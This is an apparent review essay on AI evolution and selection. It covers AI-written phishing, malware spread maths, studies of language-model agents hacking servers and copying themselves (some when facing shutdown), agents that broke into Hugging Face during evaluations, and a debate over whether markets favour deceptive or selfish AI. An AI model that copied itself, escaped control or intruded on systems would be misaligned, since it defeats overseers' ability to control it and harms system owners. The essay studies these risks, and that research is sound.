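Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda used messages from February 2022 to April 2025 to estimate how much email was written by AI. They assumed that people wrote the messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those messages to estimate how often their detectors misclassified human writing as AI writing. By April 2025, according to Barracuda, AI was generating 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which an attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

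*SoK*, a 2025 review of AI-generated phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues, cites a figure of 82% from the security company KnowBe4. That figure is for phishing emails that make some use of language models, so it doesn't show that the share rose from 51% to 82%. Two 2026 studies measured how well AI-written messages work, rather than how common they are. Together with the Columbia study, they help answer three questions about what language models changed.

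The extra variety in AI-written spam is mostly in wording. Barracuda shows spam emails that appear to be reworded versions of the same message, and AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as human-written ones. Still, the variety is somewhat useful to senders, because rewording gets past older word-based filters far more often than crude synonym replacement does.

The cost per variant has fallen most for messages that used to need individual research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) studied phishing aimed at particular people. Their automated tool produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. Using an economic model, they estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but this figure doesn't measure what criminals actually earn.

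In the same study, fully automated messages and messages written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click on a link. Having a person help the AI raised this to 56%. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) tested emails on 7,700 participants and found that AI-personalized messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic messages, so it came from the personal details, not from machine writing.

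These improvements, like the clean English of AI-written spam, came from the models' training and the tools' designers, not from repeated selection. Senders can now test many more variants, which could speed up selection as described by the breeder's equation, but only if they can tell which variants work and reuse them.

Defenders have gained from the same training. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy in a set of 381 emails, with no false alarms. The models they tested did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked to identify its intention.

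### Has spam become harder to stop?

If spam had been accumulating ability to evade filters, we would expect newer spam to be harder to filter, even for a filter trained on up-to-date examples. Goodman and colleagues report some evidence from evaluations at the Text REtrieval Conference, a US-government-supported programme for testing search and filtering methods. They tried old and new filtering methods on old and new email, and the age of the email made no material difference to how well the methods worked. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

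The simplest explanation is that spam was changing quickly without becoming much harder to detect. Goodman and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether spam was getting harder to detect or spammers were "simply rotating from one technique to another". The speed of change is also disputed. Calais Guerra and colleagues describe a 2004 analysis by Terry Sullivan, who found that most of the variation among 2,500 spam messages was unrelated to when they were sent, and called the volatility of spam a myth.

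All of this evidence predates language models. The Columbia study can't fill the gap because it includes only emails that Barracuda had detected, not the spam that got through. A better test would train the same type of filter on each year's mail up to 2026 and compare how much of the following week's spam each version misses.

Spam has persisted as a trade, although individual techniques often disappeared. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) examined fifteen years of messages and concluded that the business was becoming more capricious but not dying. People kept it going by watching test accounts, comparing results and replacing what no longer worked. Undesigned selection probably helped determine which techniques lasted, but there is little sign that it gave spam any general ability. A message only has to arrive and persuade someone, so a variant that could do more would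 have no advantage.

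## Malware and AI agents that copy themselves

Unlike spam messages, computer viruses and worms carry instructions for copying themselves. A virus attaches itself to files that people share, while a worm moves between computers without help. This makes malware (harmful software) closer to Tierra's programs, though it has had far more machines to run on. Boudry, answering readers of his essay on feral AI, calls viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software. They have circulated since the 1980s and have not taken over the internet. He expects escaped AI programs to face the same permanent arms race, with neither side winning decisively.

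How much we can learn about AI from this experiment depends on why malware stayed contained. Defenders may have removed copies fast enough, or malware may have been unable to change in ways that mattered.

### The threshold at one

The *reproduction number* is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it is removed. The number of copies tends to grow when the reproduction number is above 1, and to shrink until none are left when it is below 1. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted models of epidemics to computer viruses and worked out when an outbreak is likely. They concluded that even an imperfect defence can stop a virus from spreading widely, provided it keeps the virus below that threshold of 1.

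Suppose each copy of a virus infects one new computer every two days on average and survives for three days. The virus's reproduction number is 1.5. If better antivirus software cuts each copy's survival to 1.8 days, the number falls to 0.9. About 59% of copies will still reproduce at least once, but the virus will die out.

A lineage in which each copy makes 0.9 new copies on average may not die out immediately. One founder leads to an average of 0.9 copies in the first generation, 0.81 in the second, and so on. The average total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 copies, including the founder.

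Now suppose that each new copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a change that raises its reproduction number to 1.5, and that people release the original virus 10,000 times.

1. Each founder leads to nine new copies on average, so the releases lead to 90,000.
2. About nine of those copies carry the change.
3. Some of the nine lines die out by bad luck. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, the chance *q* that a line dies out satisfies *q* = e^(1.5(*q* − 1)). This gives *q* ≈ 0.42.
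4. The remaining 58% keep growing, so about five lines take off.

A single release has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of starting such a line, but 10,000 releases have a more than 99% chance of starting at least one. Repeated release can therefore be dangerous even when almost every line dies out.

The result also depends heavily on how close the original virus is to the threshold:

| Reproduction number before the change | Total copies per founder | Lines that take off per 10,000 releases |
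|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 58 |

Rustom Antia and colleagues made the same argument about emerging diseases in 2003. An animal virus may infect people many times and die out each time, but every short chain of infections gives it some chance to adapt. They showed that the risk of an epidemic can rise sharply when the virus's reproduction number increases, even if that number stays below 1.

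The example assumes that a single change is enough. If the virus needs two changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the first has no benefit by itself, producing one successful line would take about two million releases on average. If the first change alone raises the virus's reproduction number from 0.9 to 0.99, success becomes 11 times as likely. As in Avida, success is much more likely when the intermediate steps are useful by themselves.

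A line that starts to spread will not necessarily keep growing, because its reproduction number falls as it runs out of vulnerable machines. A virus that starts at 1.5 stops growing once a third of its potential targets are infected or immune, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.

### Why malware rarely improves by itself

Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, according to *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011). As far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of these programs. Despite the number of releases, useful changes that did not come from a programmer were rare.

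One reason is that ordinary machine code is brittle. In artificial-life systems such as Avida, from several percent to tens of percent of mutations leave the program working. Ordinary PC code tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its content.

Malware authors wrote programs that change their appearance with each copy, so that scanners looking for a known pattern would miss them. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation", because the program's behaviour stays the same. Once defenders learn to recognize that behaviour, they can detect all the disguised versions.

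They also claim that without changes in function, computer viruses will never differ in fitness. This seems too strong, since their own examples include accidental changes that helped viruses survive. Random damage to one copy of the CIH virus altered a non-essential part of its code. The damaged virus could still reproduce, and most scanners failed to recognize it. In another case, an error in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which live inside documents, and created thousands of variants. Many kept working because the original authors had written the code to continue after an error.

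These are real cases of undesigned variation, and scanners must have removed some variants more often than others. But the changes made the viruses harder to recognize and gave them no new abilities. The paper's closest example of a new ability is a virus called Pinfi, which infected worms and travelled with them. Security products did not always recognize the infected worm, so the combination helped both survive.

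Eugene Spafford had reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 review of computer viruses as a form of artificial life. As Iliopoulos and colleagues summarize it, the review confirmed that viruses did not evolve new functions. A virus that could do so would apparently have to be enormous, possibly larger than the operating system it ran on.

Malware as a whole has still changed a great deal. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware history to the way plant communities replace each other on bare ground. According to Smith, changes in the computing environment, competition between malicious programs and the responses of antivirus makers influenced which types became common. The comparison fits the evidence well. Just as trees can replace grass without any grass turning into a tree, new types of malware mostly came from human authors, not from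 older malware changing by itself.

Boudry's natural experiment therefore shows that defenders can usually live with self-copying software that people have to improve by hand. It is much weaker evidence about software that can improve itself, because hardly any malware could do so. Boudry describes viruses as "constantly mutating", which is true of their appearance but not of their abilities.

### When a language model rewrites the code

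A language model could remove the main obstacle because the programs it edits usually still run, as in the Core War experiment. If this raised the chance of a useful change in our example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it would take 100 releases instead of 10,000 to produce about five successful lines.

A rewrite that keeps a program working improves its reproduction number only if it also helps the program reach new machines or last longer on them. A model can easily write a thousand versions that look different and do the same thing, but malware already had this kind of cryptic variation.

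Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that it had found malware that used language models while running. One experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to avoid detection by having Google's Gemini rewrite the program's code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still under development and found no evidence that it could break into a victim's device or network. A hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence had already used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL ran commands generated by an openly available model.

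In both cases people designed the program and decided what the model should do. The programs also relied on a model running on someone else's computers, so whoever ran that service could cut them off. An agent that carries its own model would not have this weakness.

### Can AI agents copy themselves?

In an early report on AI agents, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Most later experiments test whether agents can copy themselves, and some test part of acquiring resources.

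In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems access to a second computing environment and asked each to create a running copy of itself there. The copy had to work even if the original stopped, so each system had to move its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that lets the model use tools. Each system had ten trials and received no step-by-step instructions.

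Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The 10% rate was one success in ten trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The general trend is more informative than the individual rates. Only models above a certain score on a test of general ability succeeded, so the ability to self-copy seems to have developed along with general competence.

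The team also tried harder scenarios, including one in which agents working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut them down. Some of the agents copied themselves without being told to. Müller and colleagues were referring to results like this when they wrote of replication without explicit prompting.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, also from 2025, breaks replication into smaller tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of a secure system, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types of task. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a task can reach 50% with a success rate of only about 7%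 per attempt. To replicate, an agent must also complete every step in the same run. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of eight steps would complete them all only 43% of the time.

#### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in a May 2026 paper, the study of unauthorized copying that Müller and colleagues cite in their reply to Boudry. They gave an agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable web server and told it to break in and install a working model there. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

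Some models refused in many of the trials. The paper leaves refusals out of its headline rates, so the last column here adds them back as failures:

| Model running the attack | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
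| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents did not have access to their own files, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Newer models have since replaced all the Claude and GPT models in the table, and current rates are probably higher.

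Claude's rapid improvement came mostly from getting the new copy working, rather than from breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run in which it did not refuse, but it usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 was much better at this last step, which seems to require only fairly ordinary skill at setting up software.

The team then tested whether copies could make further copies. In chains starting from Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. The servers had different weaknesses, so the falling rates do not show that the copies got worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It received one prompt at the start, passed it on at each step, and made all three copies in 2 hours and 41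 minutes. The team reports this as a single successful chain and gives no success rate.

For such a program to have a reproduction number above 1 at a 9% success rate, each copy would need to make more than 11 attempts against similarly weak servers before someone removed it. Successful replications took 30 to 60 minutes, and the paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At an hour per attempt, a copy could make about 240 attempts in ten days, so time would not be the limiting factor.

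Air and colleagues gave the agents a server's address, and each server had one easy weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where an attacker could find them. The server also needed a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and, for the largest Qwen model, room for about 119 GB of files. The team thinks finding reachable servers of this kind would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but did not test this. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

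File size is another limitation. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on computers used for machine learning. This is a reasonable answer for those computers, but they are also the most expensive and presumably the ones their owners watch most closely.

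#### Copying onto cheap devices

A smaller model could copy itself to many more devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with household electronics such as off-brand Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, the openly available model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process.

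Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices required no authentication, so Anthropic treats the results as an upper bound. Its researchers write that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The hardware would be slow. Anthropic connected 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes. This helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such programs to take days to double. If the population doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month, provided there were enough devices and nobody removed any copies.

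Slow growth gives defenders time, but cheap devices may be hard to clean up because there is no central server to switch off and few people check their televisions for malware. Copies that survive longer have more time to spread, which can offset the effect of slow copying on the reproduction number.

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026, with small self-copying programs possible soon after. Their forecast is about ability in a simplified test and does not estimate how many real devices such a program could reach.

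#### Would they try?

All these experiments measure what agents can do when someone asks them to or a scenario gives them a reason. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute saw no spontaneous attempts in those tests. In a 2025 study by other researchers, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers.

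A program can spread without having copying as a goal, as Tierra's parasites show, but something has to start the spread. For now, the simplest route seems to be for a person to release an AI worm deliberately, since that person can supply the instruction to spread and choose a model that does not refuse. An agent acting alone would also have to obtain its own files or install another model in its place.

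### Copying without evolution

If someone released a self-copying agent with a reproduction number above 1, its population would grow but would not necessarily evolve. In Palisade's experiments, the agents made exact copies of the model and passed on the same prompt. The installations varied, however, because agents put files in different places and wrote different startup scripts. In most of the chain experiments, researchers saved each successful machine and used it as the starting point for the next attack. A good installation could therefore in principle have helped its successors, but three rounds of copying are far too few to show whether it did.

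An AI worm would have less need to evolve than a conventional one. When a conventional worm reaches an unfamiliar type of device, it usually fails, and a person has to write a new version. An AI agent can try to work out how to infect the device, using skills it acquired in training. This could raise the worm's reproduction number from the start, without any selection.

Selection could still add to those skills if agents passed on what they had learned. A copy that inherited notes on which devices were easy to enter would have a head start. This would resemble the Lamarckian case in Lo and Zhao's model, where adaptation was far faster than under blind selection. The notes would be small, and an agent could edit them without changing the AI model's billions of parameters.

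Selection might also act on refusals. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first server, none against the second and 78% against the third. Refusals also depended on how the prompt described the task. If agents reworded the prompt before passing it on, versions that provoked fewer refusals would leave more copies, even if no agent was looking for such versions. Nobody has reported this happening, and an attacker could get the same result more quickly by retraining an open model to stop refusing.

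In a minority of successful Palisade runs, agents downloaded Qwen from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, without being told to, instead of copying it from the machine they were on. A worm that relied on such downloads would spread more easily because it would not have to carry its largest files. But each copy would inherit less from its parent, and Hugging Face could slow the worm by removing the model.

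Müller and colleagues are partly arguing about a different step from Boudry. They argue that self-copying "allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario", in which no one controls reproduction. That is correct, because copying is one of the requirements for such a transition. The permanent arms race that Boudry expects would affect whether an escaped AI's reproduction number could stay above 1. Neither point establishes how much useful variation the copies would inherit, and the self-copying experiments did not measure it.

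### The Hugging Face intrusion

In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into Hugging Face. An intrusion is different from replication, and neither intrusion nor replication is evidence of evolution. From outside, though, the incident could look like the start of the process that Müller and colleagues fear, because the agents got past a barrier and into computers that their developer does not control.

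We can use the four questions from the first section to test whether selection explains the intrusion. It could do so only if earlier agents had varied in their tendency to break into computers, and those that broke in had left more copies. An evaluation normally starts an agent from a fixed model, gives it a task and scores the result. The next run starts from the same model, whatever the last agent did, so these conditions are not normally met.

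More likely, training had made the agents good at breaking into computers and persistent in pursuing a high score, and they broke in to get one. One could test this by running fresh copies of the same model in a closed replica of the evaluation and checking whether they attempt similar intrusions from the first run.

Anthropic reported searching roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and finding three comparable cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had missed. Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, although an automated search may have overlooked others. With so many runs, even very rare behaviour will turn up occasionally, without any accumulation of small gains.

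The number of runs would matter in another way if an agent ever left a working copy of itself behind. Each escape would count as a release in the sense of the earlier example. Even if most lines of copies died out quickly, many releases could add up to a real chance that one line would keep spreading.

Developers could also select for intrusion unintentionally. If a company trained its next model on the highest-scoring runs without checking how the agents had earned their scores, any run that scored well enough by breaking into a system would become a training example. The tendency to break in could then pass from one model to the next, even though no agent had copied itself.

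## Tests, users and markets as selection on AI models

When a company trains its next model on the best runs of the last one, it passes on behaviour without any agent copying itself. People carry the behaviour of most AI models into later ones in ways like this, and tests, users and buyers influence which models they copy.

### How a model gets descendants

A popular model runs as many identical copies. These add to its market share but not to the variety of models, and they disappear when the developer retires it. For a model's traits to last longer than that, they have to reach a new model, which can happen in several ways:

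- The developer trains the old model further, or builds a new one with the same architecture, data and training procedure.
- Other people download an open model and fine-tune it or merge it with another.
- Someone trains a second model to reproduce the first one's answers. This is *distillation*, and it can work even if the first model's weights are secret.
- The model's writing ends up in the data that developers use to train later models.
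- A rival borrows a design idea from a published paper or a finished product.

A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's behaviour, while a model that only borrows a design idea may inherit almost none. Traits can also pass between unrelated models, which makes it harder to say which model descends from which. This doesn't prevent selection for a useful trait, although *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection "loses traction" when lines of descent become tangled. Bacteria also exchange genes, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

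Models can drop out at several points. Developers abandon candidates that perform badly, safety tests can block a release, companies choose one assistant over another, and users cancel. But a model that fails a safety test often goes back for more training, which is correction rather than selection and belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the technology theorist Eric Drexler argues that a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas failed intermediate versions of a model help guide the next changes made by developers or the training algorithm.

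Users can select for behaviour they never see. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants, who tell each other which model they use, what general attitude they ask it to take and how satisfied they are. Less successful users copy more successful ones. Users usually don't know their assistant's actual strategy, so they can't describe it to each other. If an assistant did well by cheating other people's assistants, the same choice of model and attitude could spread among users who didn't want to cheat anyone.

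Real markets are messier than such models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for treating families of models as an evolving population. One is that a family's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. According to the paper, its conditions are more plausible for experiments with very small models than for commercial markets. There are also few leading model families. If there were ten, a rule of thumb from population genetics implies that selection would reliably favour only advantages larger than about 10%. For smaller advantages, luck and individual managers' decisions would matter more.

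### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that these pressures will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes outcompete the first. Similarly, a business cutting costs is more likely to drop an AI system that is easy to switch off than one its daily operations depend on.

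The first example overlooks that an agent that breaks the law may bring its owner fines and lose customers. Such an agent leaves more copies only if cheating is still profitable after these losses, which will vary between markets. The second example is more convincing, because dependence protects a system even if everyone behaves legally. But old accounting software also survives because businesses depend on it, and this has not made it dangerous.

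*The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, objects that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding. Only *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses the survivors, tends to produce selfishness. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets this standard because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed, and developers can likewise reject AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

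They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition erodes safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. Nuclear power also became safer. These examples show that safety can improve under competition, but that improvement depends on people noticing failures. A plane crash is public and can ruin an airline. If an assistant gives slightly worse advice because users like agreeable answers, there may be no identifiable accident.

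The two philosophers accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its makers often can't explain how it works. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. This is true, but their own example is a little worrying, because breeders who couldn't inspect the cause of a trait had to wait for its effects, and they sometimes produced potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

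Drexler also compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, while researchers choose architectures, data and training procedures that produce useful systems. None of these steps rewards a system for preserving itself, so Drexler doesn't expect AI systems to develop a basic drive to survive by default. Models can still imitate such a drive, because they learn from the writing of people who have one.

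Drexler and Hendrycks both expect selection to cause serious harm, but Drexler thinks the main danger is that AI will become too good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms, for example, contributed to addiction and polarization by holding users' attention, which is what companies had selected them to do.

### Are many breeders still breeders?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between these two. Their breeder and ecosystem settings correspond to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral populations. They don't claim that AI is already evolving in the wild, but they think breeding offers less protection than the two philosophers suppose.

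Farmers select animals for things like milk or fur, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control domestic animals because they have more of it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so more skill gives it no new ways to act. The comparison is weaker for agents that can run code and use the internet.

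Another reason is that selection continues after release. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that even if companies select for docility, later platforms "may select for engagement, virality, or evasion of filters". Attackers would select for offensive ability. Open models are easy to copy and modify, and no single organization decides which versions spread.

Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often without thinking about it. Their varied tastes produced many kinds of dogs, and varied AI users should likewise make all AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If a platform promotes AI that keeps people hooked, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

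Some users want a formal assistant and others a playful one, and their choices may well cancel out. But nearly all buyers want lower prices, and models from different developers may face similar safety tests. Shared pressures like these can push every family of models in the same direction, however many people do the choosing.

Control over reproduction also does not guarantee control over traits. Dairy farmers controlled which cows bred and still reduced their fertility by selecting for milk. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention Darwin's term for part of this, "unconscious selection". So even if people always control which AI systems are reproduced, selection could spread traits that nobody wants.

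#### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published the paper on evolvable AI, printed a commentary that condensed Boudry's objections, along with a reply.

Müller and colleagues replied that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their visible behaviour. This limits how well developers can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests. Its failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass all the tests 5% of the time. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

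They also argue that when some experts think society could collapse, regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry's further response, in *What Does AI Want?*, is that selection on visible traits is nothing new, because breeders have always judged animals this way. He also distrusts the precautionary principle because it tends to ignore what people lose by avoiding a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution.

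Boudry argues that we can call a moth's misleading wing patterns deceptive, even though the moth doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, because its genes spread when birds are fooled. He thinks a deployed language model is different, since "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". He cites Drexler in support.

That holds for a single conversation, but less clearly for a family of models. Suppose users give high ratings to flattering but false answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train the next model. The spread of flattery then depends on how well it fools users, and the model, like the moth, doesn't need to know this. By Boudry's own standard, this would be a feedback loop that favors deception. Whether it is stronger than developers' efforts to remove the habit is an empirical question that can't be settled from the exchange.

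The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### A simulated market

Most of this debate is hypothetical, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested one possibility with language-model agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, the agents answered the same arithmetic question, such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the system replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a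 rewritten version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

The researchers ran two markets. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. A neutral condition had no money, and each round the system removed two agents at random and copied others at random. They ran each condition ten times.

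| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. At the start, the average agent in the token market earned 100 units per round and spent 309, so its money would last fewer than five rounds. Only an agent that used at most 100 tokens per round could survive indefinitely. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even.

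Claude gets this kind of arithmetic right more often when it writes out its working. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents, so the token market selected for wrong answers when it selected for short ones. Successful prompts told the agent to be "a silent calculator" or told it that "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

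No agent was working out how to save money. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, and the agents had no memory. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either.

Accuracy seemed to rise in the neutral condition, where there was no selection. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when asked to vary them. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency, and some of the improvement in the accuracy market came from the rewriting. Experiments on AI evolution need a control group because we could otherwise mistake a tendency of the rewriting model for an effect of the market.

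The market paid for wrong answers, which is the least realistic part of the experiment. A customer who checked the sums would stop buying. But people often can't or don't check the work they buy from an AI, and most AI systems face some pressure to use fewer tokens. The experiment is most relevant to tasks where both are true.

People set the payments and built the copying loop, so Boudry could reasonably call this breeding. Still, nobody chose the fall in accuracy. The result supports Müller and colleagues' concern about later selection, and it did not require an ecosystem.

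### Evidence that would favour each side

The disputed claims are about what happens over several generations of models in actual use. These observations would help:

| Claim | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks: competition selects for selfish AI | Among models of similar ability and price, those with weaker limits gain users. Several developers then weaken their own limits, although they had tried to keep them. |
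| Boudry and Friederich: people breed AI for the traits they want | Traits that people dislike become rarer in everyday use as well as in tests, and models for different customers become less alike. |
| Müller and colleagues: later users can undo a developer's choices | A trait that the developer had removed returns in modified versions of an open model, and grows stronger over several rounds of copying without anyone aiming for it. |
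| Drexler: the main danger is pleasing people too well | Users become more satisfied with each version, while independent measures of their judgement or wellbeing get worse. |

More than one row could turn out to be right, since different markets may select for different things.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of how prompts, memories, tools and merged models descend from one another. They propose this as a safety measure, but the records would also help researchers look for the third pattern. Neither their letter nor the July reply by Müller and colleagues contains data.

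Boudry's one piece of evidence that AI is being successfully domesticated is that models have been scoring better on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. We would expect better scores if selection works as Boudry says, but also if developers were selecting for models that merely do well on the tests. To tell which explanation is right, we also need measurements of behaviour outside the tests.

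Good behaviour soon after AI escapes human control would be weak evidence too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems that first evolves under a penalty for acting in its own interest. When the penalty ends, the mix of types doesn't change at once, so alignment shortly afterwards may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. A reader of Boudry's essay similarly observed that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred.

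### Copying models by their test scores

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examines what happens when developers choose parents by test score. The simulation contains no language models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers:

- *a*, its alignment signal, which is how much it raises or lowers the model's test score.
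- *v*, its true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world.

A belief with positive *a* and negative *v* scores well but does harm. Eicher calls such a belief deceptive, though it involves no intent to deceive. The correlation between *a* and *v* is ρ (rho). At ρ = 1 the test measures true value perfectly, and at ρ = 0 the score gives no information about it.

#### The starting share

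In the simplest version, *v* and *a* both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before any selection, the share of beliefs that score well but do harm is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The formula comes from the angle between two lines. One can generate each belief by drawing two independent numbers, *v* and *z*, from the standard normal distribution and setting *a* = ρ*v* + √(1 − ρ²)*z*.

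1. Plot *v* and *z* as a point on a graph. Every direction from the centre is equally likely, so the share of points in a wedge is its angle divided by 2π, the angle of a full circle.
2. Points with *v* < 0 lie on one side of a line through the centre. Points with *a* > 0 lie on one side of another such line.
3. The points that satisfy both conditions form a wedge with an angle of arccos(ρ).
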